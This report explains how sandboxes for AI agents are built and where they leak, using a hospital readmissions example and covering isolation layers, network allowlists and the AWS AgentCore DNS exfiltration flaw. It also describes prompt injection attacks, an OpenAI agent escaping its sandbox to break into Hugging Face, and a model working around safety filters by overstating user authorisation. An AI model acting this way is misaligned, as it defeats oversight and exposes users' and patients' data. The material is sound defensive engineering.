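# Sandboxes for AI agents in data science and research: how they are set up, what they protect and where they fall short

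## What a sandbox is and what agents do in one

A sandbox is a computing environment that limits which files, machines, networks and services the code running inside it can reach. (A "regulatory sandbox", in which an authority lets firms try new products under supervision, is something else.) Engineers have long used sandboxes to run software they did not trust, and they now use them for AI agents too. An agent is a language model connected to tools, which it uses over many steps to complete a task. Much of its work is code that no person reads before it runs. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) defines sandboxing for agents as giving each component explicit limits: a restricted view of the files, bounded network access, and no credentials (passwords, keys or tokens) unless someone has explicitly granted them.

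Many agents run without such limits. Prasakis (2026) surveyed 80 people for *SideKernel*. Of the 68 who used coding agents, fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. This is only a rough estimate, because the respondents came from a Zurich startup community, Georgia Tech forums and Prasakis's contacts. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes authorised attempts to break into two large systems. Both let agents run arbitrary code with excessive privileges, unrestricted file access and an open outbound connection.

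Suppose a hospital analyst gives an agent a file of 50,000 hospital stays and asks for a model that predicts which patients will be readmitted within 30 days. Each row covers one stay and lists the patient's age, admission and discharge dates, diagnoses, a short comment typed on the ward, and whether the patient came back. The file is pseudonymised, which means that a code replaces the direct identifiers (here, name and hospital number) but the rows still describe individuals.

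### The agent loop

A language model cannot open that file itself, because it only takes in and produces text. The software around it, called the harness, passes it text, runs its tool calls and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, a list of available tools and a description of the local environment. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, such as a request to run a shell command. The harness runs any command the model requests, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer, which can take hundreds of calls. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), production harnesses limit the number of steps, the cost and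 the running time, because the loop could otherwise run indefinitely.

In the hospital's case, the first call would probably load the file and print the column names and a few sample rows. Later calls might count missing values, fit a regression, or retry after an error. The model receives information about the patients only through output that the harness copies into a prompt. Unless the hospital runs the model on its own machines, the harness sends that prompt to the company that hosts the model.

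The loop also explains why "the agent runs in a sandbox" can mean different things, so anyone assessing a setup needs to know which tools the sandbox covers. Codex applies its sandbox only to its own shell tool, as Bolin notes, and tools that the user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. Similarly, the AI company Anthropic says in the documentation for its agent Claude Code that the built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, while the file tools and add-on servers run directly on the user's machine. For unattended work, Anthropic advises putting the whole process inside a boundary. Google Cloud's *Sandboxes overview* deliberately separates the agent's decision logic, which runs in a trusted "runtime", from the scripts it generates, which run in a separate sandbox.

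### Three setups

A data science workspace is an environment, such as a notebook server, with data, software and permissions already attached. An agent may work in the analyst's own workspace or in a code interpreter, a hosted sandbox in which a model runs the code it writes, usually on files the user supplies. *AgentBay* (Piao, Min and colleagues, 2025), which describes Alibaba Cloud's sandbox service, gives the typical case: someone who does not program asks for a plot of quarterly sales, and the agent writes and runs the script. The paper says the sandbox for such work should have no network access, limit memory use and return only the charts. The readmissions task belongs in this setup, with the sensitive material inside the sandbox from the start. That material may stay there for a while, since Google Cloud lets a code-execution sandbox persist for up to 14 days so that long tasks can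 resume.

Research and evaluation sandboxes hold agents that run experiments or are themselves being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) classifies the isolation of such tests by which tools the model gets, how well the sandbox is separated from the host machine, and what the network lets through. According to *Sandboxing*, part of the documentation for UK AISI's Inspect evaluation software, the main evaluation process handles the model's tool calls, but the shell commands and Python code behind them often need a dedicated environment with its own files for each test item. For a cybersecurity test, that environment may include several networked machines for the agent to attack. The data in these sandboxes is often worth little to a thief, and the main concern is what a capable agent might do to systems outside them.

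The API testing setup is for agents that act through outside services. An API is the interface through which one program calls another, and an agent with access to the right ones can send messages, make payments or update records. Developers test such agents against stand-ins for the real service, called test doubles, such as a mock, a recording or a provider's test mode. A language model can also simulate the service, and *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) names ToolEmu as an early and widely cited example. Test and live systems need to be kept apart because an agent that confuses them can damage real data. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. It is my fault"), reported that an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for the test one and wiped it, and that backups recovered only part of the data. If the hospital later wants its agent to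 write risk scores into the patient record system, it will first need a stand-in for that system.

### What a sandbox can protect

A sandbox may offer separate protections for the host machine it runs on, the other users of that machine or service, the data inside it, and the outside world. Prasakis distinguishes a "south" boundary, between the sandbox and its host, from a "north" boundary, between the sandbox and every other machine. The south boundary keeps an agent from installing malware or deleting files on the host. The north boundary keeps it from sending the data in the sandbox to a stranger and from using the sandbox to attack others.

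Different mechanisms enforce the two boundaries. The agent is separated from the host by a container, an isolated group of processes that shares the host's operating system kernel, or by a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Protecting the data depends mostly on controlling egress, the traffic that leaves the sandbox. **Protecting the host machine and the other users does not protect the data inside.** Even if the hospital ran its agent in the strongest virtual machine available, a single line of code could send all 50,000 stays elsewhere if that machine had an open internet connection.

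According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, any approach that allows outbound network traffic can leak whatever the agent can read, and any approach that leaves the project folder writable lets the agent alter its contents. Isolation also doesn't change what the model's provider receives, since the prompts and the files the agent reads are sent there with or without a sandbox. Even a table or trained model that an analyst legitimately takes away can reveal something about patients, which is why secure research environments (controlled platforms where approved researchers analyse sensitive data in place) review files before releasing them.

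Commercial terms tend to follow the same split. Google Cloud includes isolation from the host and from other sandboxes in the product, but leaves the customer to configure the security perimeter that prevents unauthorised egress. AgentBay gives each session its own virtual machine and by default blocks inbound traffic and traffic between sessions, which keeps customers separate. Piao and colleagues make Alibaba Cloud responsible for the integrity of the sandbox and the customer responsible for what happens in it, including resistance to prompt injection. A hospital that rents a sandbox on such terms gets good protection for the provider's machines and other customers, but remains largely responsible for protecting its patients' records.

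Prasakis cites an incident in which an OpenAI agent system found and exploited a chain of vulnerabilities and escaped its sandbox. It got past OpenAI's network controls, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

### Where the harm comes from

Some of the harm comes from ordinary mistakes. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a developer's allegation that Claude Code did this. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, read all the variables on the machine instead, and leaked live passwords. These are press accounts of single cases, so they don't show how often such mistakes happen, but they do show that data can leak without an attacker. The readmissions agent could leak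 data by printing a few hundred full rows while debugging, or could overwrite the only copy of the file.

Prompt injection, by contrast, requires an attacker, who hides instructions in data that an agent reads. The agent may follow them as if its user had given them. Willison (2025), who coined the term, explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that this happens because the user's request and the contents of a web page reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and models cannot reliably weigh instructions by their source. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden text that tells the reader to forward a month of internal messages. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, a vulnerable agent forwards the messages, and the attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

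How often this works depends heavily on the model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, left no sign of it in its final reply. Every model failed on some attempts, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The attackers could read the conversation up to that point and knew which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for a single exchange. Newer models do better, some of them much better. Anthropic's *System Card* reports results for Claude Fable 5.1 on a benchmark from the same organisers: a single attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds is 1.0%. For most of the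 other developers' models in the comparison, the figure at 15 attempts is between 24% and 53%. Even a 1% chance matters when one success can expose 50,000 hospital stays and the attacker can try again for almost nothing.

A model may also go past the limits set for it to complete its task. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 (Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards), it caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. The model did this to finish the user's job, and such cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Agents produce very large numbers of completions, so even that rate could still mean many cases. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files beyond its environment, an incident Anthropic rates as low in severity.

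Prasakis argues that sandbox designers should assume the agent is hostile and has full control of everything inside, whatever the cause. This seems right for the boundary itself, but the cause matters more for the measures around it. For example, a read-only copy of the file prevents accidental overwriting but doesn't stop the agent from following an injected instruction to send the data away.

### The dangerous combination

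An agent is vulnerable to data theft by prompt injection when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The attacker needs all three, so removing any one blocks the theft.

The readmissions agent can end up with the full set without anyone deciding that it should. It already has the patient file. When its script fails, it looks up the documentation of a statistics package on the web, and someone has planted instructions on that page. The model follows them and writes code that puts patient rows into a web request. The agent never escapes the sandbox, which works as configured throughout. Planted instructions could also arrive in the ward comments, if any of that text comes from outside the hospital. Data can leave in many ways, and Willison mentions API calls, loading an image, and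 even a link that the user clicks. He also distrusts products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, a rate that counts as failure in web security.

The test covers only theft by an attacker. It doesn't cover cases like the one in Udinmwen's report, where the assistant leaked passwords without reading anything hostile, or the rows that go to the model's provider by design.

Removing one of the ingredients is difficult. Wang and Zheng (2026) point out in *Sandlock* that confining a single process cannot do it, because a legitimate step often needs all of them at once. They propose splitting the task into stages with different limits, so that a stage that reads private data has no network, and a stage that can call outside services receives that data only through an explicit channel. Readmissions modelling divides quite well this way. One stage can fetch the packages and read their documentation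 before the patient file is present, and another can then fit the model with the internet switched off. An agent that answers patients' emails would be much harder to divide, since the private data, the untrusted text and the outgoing message all belong to the same step. Even in the readmissions case, the connection to the AI model has to stay open while the agent works on the patient file, and every row that the code prints is sent over it.

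## How code is separated from the host machine

The readmissions script opens the patient file through the kernel, the core of the operating system, by making a request known as a system call. Programs also make system calls to start other programs and to send data over a network. The kernel has full control of the machine, so a program that exploits a kernel flaw can gain that control too. gVisor's *Security Model*, part of the documentation for an open-source isolation tool from Google, gives the example of Dirty Cow, a timing error in Linux that let an ordinary program take over system memory.

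Sandbox operators can choose among four levels of isolation. The levels differ mainly in which kernel handles the code's system calls, and so in how much a kernel flaw would expose.

### Restrictions on a single process

In the lightest form of separation, the code runs as an ordinary program on the host, and the host's kernel checks its system calls against a set of rules. On Linux, Landlock limits which files and network ports a program can use, and seccomp blocks chosen system calls. Any programs the code starts inherit the same limits.

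Wang and Zheng's tool, Sandlock, combines the two. It passes rules that the user can set in advance straight to the kernel, and leaves decisions that depend on what the code is doing, such as which server it is trying to contact, to a supervisor program outside the sandbox. The supervisor copies the requested address, checks the copy and opens the connection itself, so the code can't swap in a different address after the check. Sandlock can also store file changes separately until the user accepts or discards them, which would stop the readmissions agent from accidentally overwriting the only copy of the patient file.

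Sandlock enforced its policy in all ten of Wang and Zheng's checks, which included trying to read a forbidden file and exceed a memory limit. The checks show that the rules work when the kernel itself works correctly, but Wang and Zheng leave kernel flaws out of scope and recommend a microVM where hostile users share a machine. gVisor's introduction for security researchers describes code confined only by such rules as "only one system call away from host compromise". It also says that the rules have to fit the particular program, and that a generic set which works for most programs must leave most of the kernel open. Fitting the rules is hard with agents, because nobody knows in advance what code they will write.

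Claude Code's built-in command sandbox also works at this level, using bubblewrap on Linux and Apple's Seatbelt on a Mac. According to Anthropic, commands in the sandbox can by default write only to the working folder but can read almost every file on the computer. An analyst who keeps other patient files on the same laptop therefore has to block access to those folders.

### Containers

A container gives a group of processes its own view of the file system, the running programs and the network. Code inside the container can't open host files outside that view. Its system calls still go to the host's kernel, usually through a filter. Docker, the best-known container software, blocks about 44 types of system call by default, according to Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*.

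Every container on a machine shares the host's kernel, so one exploitable kernel flaw can expose the host and all the other containers. A container is not much better than process restrictions against that kind of attack. Its practical advantage is that it starts with its own files, and the operator adds only the host folders that the task needs. A careless operator can undo this, for example by letting the sandbox reach Docker's control channel, which effectively gives it access to the whole host.

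### gVisor

gVisor places a second kernel between the code and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program in "user space", the part of the system where applications run. It intercepts every system call and handles it in its own code.

If the readmissions script requests its own process number, the Sentry looks it up in a table it keeps for the sandbox and returns it, so the request never reaches the host's kernel. Some calls need something from the host. To open a file, for instance, the Sentry may use a companion program called the Gofer, which has slightly more privileges and provides only files that the configuration allows. The Sentry can make a limited set of calls to the host itself, but it never passes on the calls made by the sandboxed code.

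An attacker would therefore have to break the Sentry and then the host's kernel, and the two share no code. gVisor's developers also wrote the Sentry in Go, a language that prevents many of the memory errors behind kernel exploits. However, code in the sandbox can't use any Linux feature that the Sentry lacks. gVisor also offers little protection against side-channel attacks, in which one program infers another's secrets from the behaviour of the processor they share.

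### MicroVMs

A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, which answers the code's system calls inside the machine. When the virtual machine needs something from outside, the processor passes control to a hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines on the host. Firecracker runs microVMs, which leave out most of the simulated hardware of a conventional virtual machine, so there is less code for attackers to exploit. Kata Containers runs each workload on a container platform in a lightweight virtual machine.

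An attacker who exploits a flaw in the inner kernel gains control of only that virtual machine. To reach the host, the attacker also needs a flaw in the hypervisor or in the software that simulates the hardware. In their documentation, gVisor's developers call virtual machines the gold standard of isolation, but argue that they are not automatically safer than gVisor, because simulating a device can involve more complicated code than handling a system call. The developers have an interest in saying so, but Anthropic makes the same point and rates both options as excellent if the operator sets them up correctly.

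Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes how the company has used both. Code that Claude writes on claude.ai runs in gVisor, while Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine. Anthropic reports that gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors were dependable, and that the component that failed was a network filter it had built itself. This is one company's account of its own products, but it suggests that a hospital already using gVisor or a microVM should look for weaknesses in the parts it has added around them.

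Stronger isolation also makes monitoring harder. Companies that evaluated Cowork found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside its virtual machine. A hospital that relies on such software would have the same problem. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### What each level costs

| Level | Start-up | Cost while running | Source |
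|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions (Sandlock) | About 5 ms added | None measurable in a test with the Redis database | Wang and Zheng |
| Container (Docker) | About 260 ms to run a trivial command | Redis ran at about 76% of full speed | Wang and Zheng |
| gVisor | No comparable figure | Almost none for computation; simple system calls take about twice as long; constantly opening and closing files can be 10 to 200 times slower | Anthropic |
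| MicroVM (Firecracker) | Under 125 ms to boot | Under 5 MiB of extra memory per machine | Anthropic |

These figures are only roughly comparable. Wang and Zheng tested their own tool on a single six-core workstation. Their Docker figure covers a whole command from start to finish, while the Firecracker figure covers only booting. Virtual machines usually run computation at close to full speed but lose some speed on memory and networking.

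For the readmissions task, start-up time hardly matters. Even if the harness started a new Docker container for each of 200 commands, the delays would total less than a minute, and using one sandbox for the whole session would avoid nearly all of that. Start-up time matters more for a coding assistant that runs dozens of short commands a minute while a developer waits.

gVisor would also slow the analysis only slightly. Fitting a model to 50,000 rows is mostly computation, and gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports minimal overhead for data processing and machine learning. Installing a statistics package with thousands of small files would be slower. In a post published by gVisor (2021), engineers at the Chinese financial technology company Ant reported that 70% of their applications on gVisor had less than 1% overhead and another 25% had less than 3%. They had first worked to remove bottlenecks,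 so a new user might see more overhead. Even so, speed is a weak reason to run this kind of analysis in an ordinary container.

### A hardened configuration, line by line

Large organisations often run containers through Kubernetes, software that distributes them across a group of machines called a cluster. Its basic unit is the pod, which holds one or more containers. Agent Sandbox is an open-source Kubernetes add-on. According to its *Code Execution* documentation, each agent sandbox is a separate pod, and the add-on can keep a pool of pods ready so that a new one is available quickly. gVisor and Kata are optional, so an operator who selects neither gets an ordinary container.

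Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, gives a hardened configuration for such a sandbox. Its main settings are:

- `runtimeClassName: gvisor` runs the pod on gVisor. On Microsoft's Azure service, a different value selects Kata.
- `automountServiceAccountToken: false` keeps a credential out of the sandbox. Kubernetes normally gives each pod a service token, which programs can use to call the cluster's control interface. Code that analyses a file has no need for one.
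- `runAsNonRoot: true` prevents the container from running as root, the administrator account. Two related settings stop programs from gaining extra privileges later and remove special powers, such as changing the network configuration.
- `seccompProfile: RuntimeDefault` turns on the container software's standard filter for system calls.
- The `image` line pins the image, the package of software from which the container starts, by giving a fingerprint computed from its contents. If someone replaces the image, the fingerprint no longer matches. Pinning guarantees that the same software runs every time, but doesn't show that the software is safe.
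- `readOnlyRootFilesystem: true` makes the system files read-only. The agent can't, for example, replace the installed copy of Python with an altered one that a later step would run.
- `limits` allows one processor core, 1 GiB of memory and 512 MiB of temporary disk space. A runaway script then uses up its own allowance and leaves the rest of the machine alone. At around 2 KB per stay, the patient file would take up about 100 MB, so it would fit.
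- The `scratch` volume, also limited to 512 MiB, gives the code a folder for its working files. Kubernetes deletes the volume along with the pod.

Nothing in the file deletes the sandbox after the session, so the software that requested the sandbox has to delete it. Podala Narasimha recommends a fresh sandbox for every session, because a sandbox that persists across users can carry material from one user to the next. In one of Agent Sandbox's examples, the agent shuts its sandbox down after every run. For the hospital, deleting the sandbox also removes any patient rows the script left in its working files, unless someone has attached permanent storage.

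The configuration doesn't limit the number of processes, whereas a comparable Docker command in Anthropic's guide allows at most 100. The network rules are in a separate policy. The configuration also doesn't include the patient file, so the hospital would have to mount it (make it visible inside the sandbox) and should make it read-only.

Podala Narasimha argues for the design by reasoning through examples, and reports no measurements of how well it resists attack or how much it slows the work. In one example, injected instructions lead the agent to write a script that looks for a service token and then attacks the kernel. The script finds no token, and its attack would have to get through gVisor or Kata to reach the host. The remaining risk is a flaw in gVisor or Kata, so someone has to keep them up to date. Google's Kubernetes service offers a managed version of Agent Sandbox with gVisor,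 and Microsoft's offers Kata. Amazon's has no managed equivalent, so its customers must install and patch the isolation software themselves.

### Graphics processors and large datasets

Graphics processors (GPUs), which speed up the training of large models, weaken the separation because programs control them through a driver in the host's kernel. gVisor can't replace that driver with its own code. As gVisor's *GPU Support* explains, it passes programs' requests to the driver with minimal changes. This keeps GPU work fast, but gVisor must add support for each driver version separately. The original design document, gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), rules out isolating GPU workloads from each other more than the driver and hardware already do. An attacker inside the sandbox may therefore be able to exploit a driver flaw that gVisor doesn't block.

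Container software for GPUs has also had security flaws. Edera's *I Looked at the GPU Stack at KubeCon* describes vulnerabilities that the security company Wiz found in NVIDIA's container toolkit, which could let a malicious image escape its container. Edera sells isolation products, so readers should treat its broader warnings about GPUs with some caution, but these flaws have public identifiers and are a good reason to control which images a cluster will run.

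With a microVM, the operator can instead give the virtual machine a whole GPU, which is called passthrough. This takes more administration. NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Confidential Containers and Kata* lists several extra components for each machine, including one that assigns all of that machine's GPUs to passthrough. The simplest choice for the readmissions model is to leave GPUs out of its sandbox, since it doesn't need one, but a hospital training a model on medical scans would.

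An archive of scans would not fit into 512 MiB of temporary space, so the operator has to mount the folder where it is stored. The University of Cambridge's *docker sandboxes for agentic ai*, guidance on a microVM product from Docker, advises adding folders only when the agent needs them, because each one widens what the agent can read or change. Cowork lets users choose between read-only access, full access, and an intermediate mode in which the agent can write files but not delete them. Its developers also had to account for links, since a link in a permitted folder can point to a file outside it.

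How the data is stored also affects speed. gVisor adds little time to reading one large file, but it would slow down reading an archive of a million small images, because each one has to be opened and closed separately. Packing the images into fewer, larger files would avoid much of the delay.

### Tools that run outside the sandbox

Even a microVM confines only what runs inside it, and command sandboxes such as Claude Code's do not cover the agent's other tools. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, permission rules limit which files Claude Code's file editor can open, but connectors run as separate programs on the host without constraints. Connectors link the agent to services such as databases or email.

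Suppose the hospital analyst connects the agent to the patient database through a connector that runs on the analyst's laptop and uses the analyst's password. Even if the agent's Python code runs in a well-configured virtual machine, the connector's queries run outside it. If the password gives access to every patient's records, so does the connector, regardless of the sandbox's restrictions on the Python code.

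Developers sometimes have good reasons to leave tools outside the sandbox. Anthropic at first ran the whole Cowork agent in a virtual machine, but the product became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent loop out so that Claude could still respond and help with the fault. It also moved local connectors out, partly because some had to work with databases and other programs on the host. According to Anthropic's support pages, code now runs in the virtual machine, while file reads and writes, web fetches and local connectors run directly on the device under a separate permission system. Anthropic judges that moving the agent loop reduced security only slightly, because the code the agent writes is still confined. It leaves administrators to decide which connectors to allow.

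Some settings also let commands run outside the sandbox. In the version that Anthropic's sandboxing guide describes, if the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. When a command fails because of the sandbox's limits, the agent may ask to run it again outside. Administrators can turn off both behaviours, and should do so when patient data is involved. Relying on users to refuse such requests is risky, since Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of permission prompts.

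Files can also cause trouble after they leave the sandbox. In July 2026, The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported that security researchers had found several coding tools in which programs on the host trusted files that the agent had written inside its sandbox. An agent can therefore affect the host through anything it writes that the host later trusts. If the readmissions analyst wants to keep the agent's script and run it again next month, someone should read it first, or the analyst should run it in a sandbox again.

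### The patient file inside the boundary

If the hospital uses the hardened configuration and mounts the patient file read-only, the agent can't overwrite the file and could damage the host only through a serious flaw in gVisor. The agent can still read all 50,000 stays, because the task requires it, and so can anyone who takes control of the agent through prompt injection.

gVisor's performance guide makes a similar point about databases. Putting a trusted database in a sandbox may bring little benefit, because the users' data is already inside and an attacker has no need to break out. The readmissions sandbox is in much the same position, whether it is a container or a microVM.

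## How the network boundary is set and where it leaks

In the readmissions sandbox, the patients' privacy depends on where the code can send data. To reach another machine, a program usually looks up the machine's numeric address from its name, using the domain name system (DNS), and then opens a connection to that address. On many platforms the lookup and the connection travel by different routes, so a rule that blocks connections can leave lookups working. Data could leave Amazon's code interpreter through DNS lookups, even in a setting that Amazon had described as completely isolated.

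### Four network settings

Most platforms offer some version of the four settings below. The analyst's choice determines which everyday tasks the agent can do.

| Setting | Installing a package | Fetching public data | Calling an outside API |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Fails, unless the sandbox already contains the package | Fails, unless someone copies the data in first | Fails |
| Allowlist enforced by a proxy | Works if the list includes the package index | Works for listed sites | Works for listed services |
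| Private network | Works from an internal package mirror | Works from internal copies | Works for internal services; outside ones need an extra route |
| Open internet | Works | Works | Works |

Many analyses can run without a network because they need only common packages and a file. The agent itself, however, often needs a connection to reach its model. Docker's *Policies*, which covers the company's agent sandboxes, describes a "Locked Down" preset that blocks all outgoing traffic, including traffic to the model's provider. An agent that runs entirely inside such a sandbox stops working. If the harness runs outside and only the generated code runs inside, the analyst can block the sandbox's network access completely.

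An allowlist is a list of the only destinations the sandbox may contact. To enforce it, the operator sends all outgoing traffic through a proxy or firewall outside the sandbox, which checks each destination and drops anything unlisted. Tuttle (2026), who works for the cloud hosting company Vercel, explains in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that Vercel runs its firewall on the host so that even code with full control of the sandbox can't switch it off.

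Writing the list takes some trial and error. *Control which domains your AI agents can access* (2026), a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lists two domains for installing Python packages, pypi.org and pythonhosted.org. It also warns that a page on an approved site may not display properly until the operator adds the other domains it loads content from. If the readmissions agent needed a public table of neighbourhood deprivation, the analyst might have to approve the statistics office's site and then the separate site that stores its files.

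In a private network, the customer decides which machines the sandbox can reach. A hospital could give the agent access to a database, a folder of public datasets and a package mirror (an internal server that supplies software packages), but no route to the internet. The hospital then has to maintain all three.

Open internet access makes both legitimate work and data theft easier. It is the default on Vercel, according to Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, so analysts have it unless they change the network settings.

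Operators can also change the setting partway through a task. On Vercel, they can install packages and download data with the network open, then close it without restarting the sandbox. It would be safer for a hospital to close the general internet connection before the patient file arrives, because a malicious package could otherwise read the file and send it out during installation.

### Amazon's Public, Sandbox and VPC modes

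AgentCore Code Interpreter, part of Amazon's Bedrock AI service, runs an agent's code in Firecracker microVMs, which isolate it strongly from the host. AWS's *Resource management* describes three network modes, from which the customer chooses one.

Public mode gives the code the whole internet. Packages install, public datasets download and outside APIs respond. Amazon recommends it for development and testing.

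Sandbox mode gives access to S3, Amazon's file storage service, and otherwise blocks the public internet. In an example from Serverless, a company that makes tools for deploying cloud applications, an agent fetches data from GitHub's public API, which works in Public mode but would fail in Sandbox mode. Installing a package from the public index fails for the same reason, although AWS says most common packages come pre-installed. An analyst who needs public data can put a copy in S3 first.

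VPC mode connects the interpreter to a virtual private cloud, a private network inside Amazon's cloud whose rules the customer sets. According to AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and tools for VPC*, the code can at first communicate only with resources in that network. The customer can add private connections to Amazon services such as S3 and write rules that allow, for example, traffic to one database on one port. Internet access requires a NAT gateway, which forwards outgoing traffic. Whether the code can install packages or use APIs therefore depends on how the customer has set up the network.

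AWS replaces an interpreter when its network mode changes, so an analyst can't install packages in Public mode and then restrict the same environment's network access by moving it to Sandbox mode. In VPC mode, the customer can change the firewall rules instead.

### The name lookups in Sandbox mode

Amazon originally advertised Sandbox mode as providing "complete isolation with no external access". On 1 September 2025, researchers at the security company BeyondTrust reported to AWS that code in this mode could still look up external domain names. BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) describes how the researchers used these lookups to send instructions in and carry data out. In their demonstration, the attack began with instructions in a data file that the agent read. Although the microVM worked as intended and the sandbox still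 reported no network access, they retrieved customer details and credentials that they had planted in S3.

The attack needed a way to get hostile code into the interpreter, which is easy with agents because prompt injection can supply the code. Its reach depended on what the interpreter could read, and that was a great deal if the customer had given it an overly broad role (the set of permissions a cloud system grants to a program).

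AWS reproduced the problem within days and deployed a fix on 1 November 2025, but told BeyondTrust on 17 November that it had withdrawn the fix. On 23 December it said it would change its description of the mode instead. SC Media reports the same sequence. AWS rated the flaw's severity 7.5 out of 10 and sent the researcher a $100 gift card for its merchandise shop.

BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026. AWS said publicly that its services were "operating as expected", that Sandbox mode needed lookups for code to find S3, and that customers who wanted complete isolation should use VPC mode. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* also reported that AWS considered the behaviour intended. AWS now promises "limited external network access" in its documentation.

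AWS closed the channel after all on 15 April 2026, and data can no longer leave through lookups, according to BeyondTrust's updated post. An independent test of all three modes on 26 April by Gebala, a cloud engineer, supports this (*AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, 2026). In Sandbox mode, lookups of Google and GitHub failed, lookups of Amazon's own services succeeded, and the code could connect only to S3. Sandbox mode could therefore find S3 without resolving every name on the internet, which weakens Amazon's original argument for leaving lookups open.

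Gebala found a similar gap in VPC mode, the option AWS had recommended. The test network had no route to the internet, and connections to outside machines timed out. Code inside could still look up google.com, because the customer's rules for ordinary traffic don't apply to Amazon's DNS lookup service. When Gebala added Amazon's separate DNS filter and allowed only Amazon's domain names, the outside lookups failed and the permitted ones still worked. Gebala tested one account in one region and did not send any data out through the gap. However, AWS's *Prevent data exfiltration* confirms that such lookups do not pass through the network firewall, and it recommends turning on the DNS filter as one of the first steps in controlling egress.

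AWS's ready-made compliance rule, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, doesn't detect this gap. Customers can run it against their accounts, and it marks a custom interpreter as non-compliant if it uses Public or Sandbox mode and compliant if it uses VPC mode. But the rule checks only the mode, so an interpreter in a private network with unfiltered lookups, or even an open route to the internet, would also pass. A hospital that passes the check still has to show an auditor how its network is configured.

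Judging by Gebala's results, the current Sandbox mode lets less out than a carelessly built VPC. For patient data, a VPC with a DNS filter and no internet route is still the better choice, because the hospital can inspect and log its own rules. In Sandbox mode, the hospital depends on Amazon's settings, which changed several times in eight months.

### When the permitted destination receives the data

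An allowlist controls which service a program can contact, but usually not whose account there receives the data. Thousands of organisations keep files in S3, Amazon's storage service, and an attacker can open an account there too. AWS warns that hijacked code with access to S3 could copy sensitive files into storage that an outsider controls. The firewall would allow the transfer because connections to S3 are on the allowlist.

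Broad allowlist entries make this worse. One of AWS's example allowlists includes everything under amazonaws.com, which the same guide warns covers public storage and programs run by other customers. AWS's *Network architecture*, the documentation for a sample agent platform, permits a group of GitHub addresses and names GitHub Pages, a service for publishing websites, as a possible way for data to leave. A package index can also leak data, even if the agent only downloads from it, because each download request sends some text to the server. Tuttle's list of known ways out of a sandbox includes a trusted package service that attackers turned into a relay, so even an internal mirror needs limits on what it can contact.

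An approved server may also forward the data it receives. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filtering that the security startup AIR reported in October 2026. The flaw could lead an approved server to pass data to an unapproved one, and Vercel had not yet found a patch at the time of the article.

Operators can reduce the risk by controlling the account as well as the service. An example policy from AWS blocks access to any S3 storage outside the customer's own organisation. For the readmissions agent, the hospital could go further and allow access to only one storage folder, containing public data that the agent can read but not change. On Vercel, an operator can allow only certain kinds of request to an approved site, or send every request through its own proxy, which inspects the contents.

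The firewall can examine the contents only if it decrypts the traffic. AWS suggests doing this to search for patterns such as personal details or credentials. That would probably catch an agent that carelessly included a patient table in a request. Deliberately disguised data is much harder to recognise, so a hospital shouldn't approve more destinations just because it has a content filter.

### Gaps in filtering by name and by address

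Filtering by name suits modern web services, which often change their IP addresses or share them with unrelated sites. For encrypted traffic, the firewall usually reads the destination's name from the unencrypted opening of the connection. The program in the sandbox supplies that name, and the firewall can't see the request that follows. Vercel acknowledges that a program can therefore give an approved name and then send its request to a different site on the same infrastructure. Many hosting providers reject such mismatches, but the operator can't count on it. AWS (2025) released a preview of a proxy intended to stop programs from faking the name.

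Some traffic has no readable name, and AWS warns in a guide for schools that modern browsers increasingly encrypt the name. Filters also cover only certain kinds of connection. E2B, another sandbox provider, filters by name only on the two standard web ports and uses address rules for other ports, according to its *internet access* documentation. An E2B allowlist based on names also permits traffic to a public DNS server by default, so that names resolve. An analyst who added one approved site to a closed sandbox could therefore open a second channel without noticing, though E2B lets users turn this default off.

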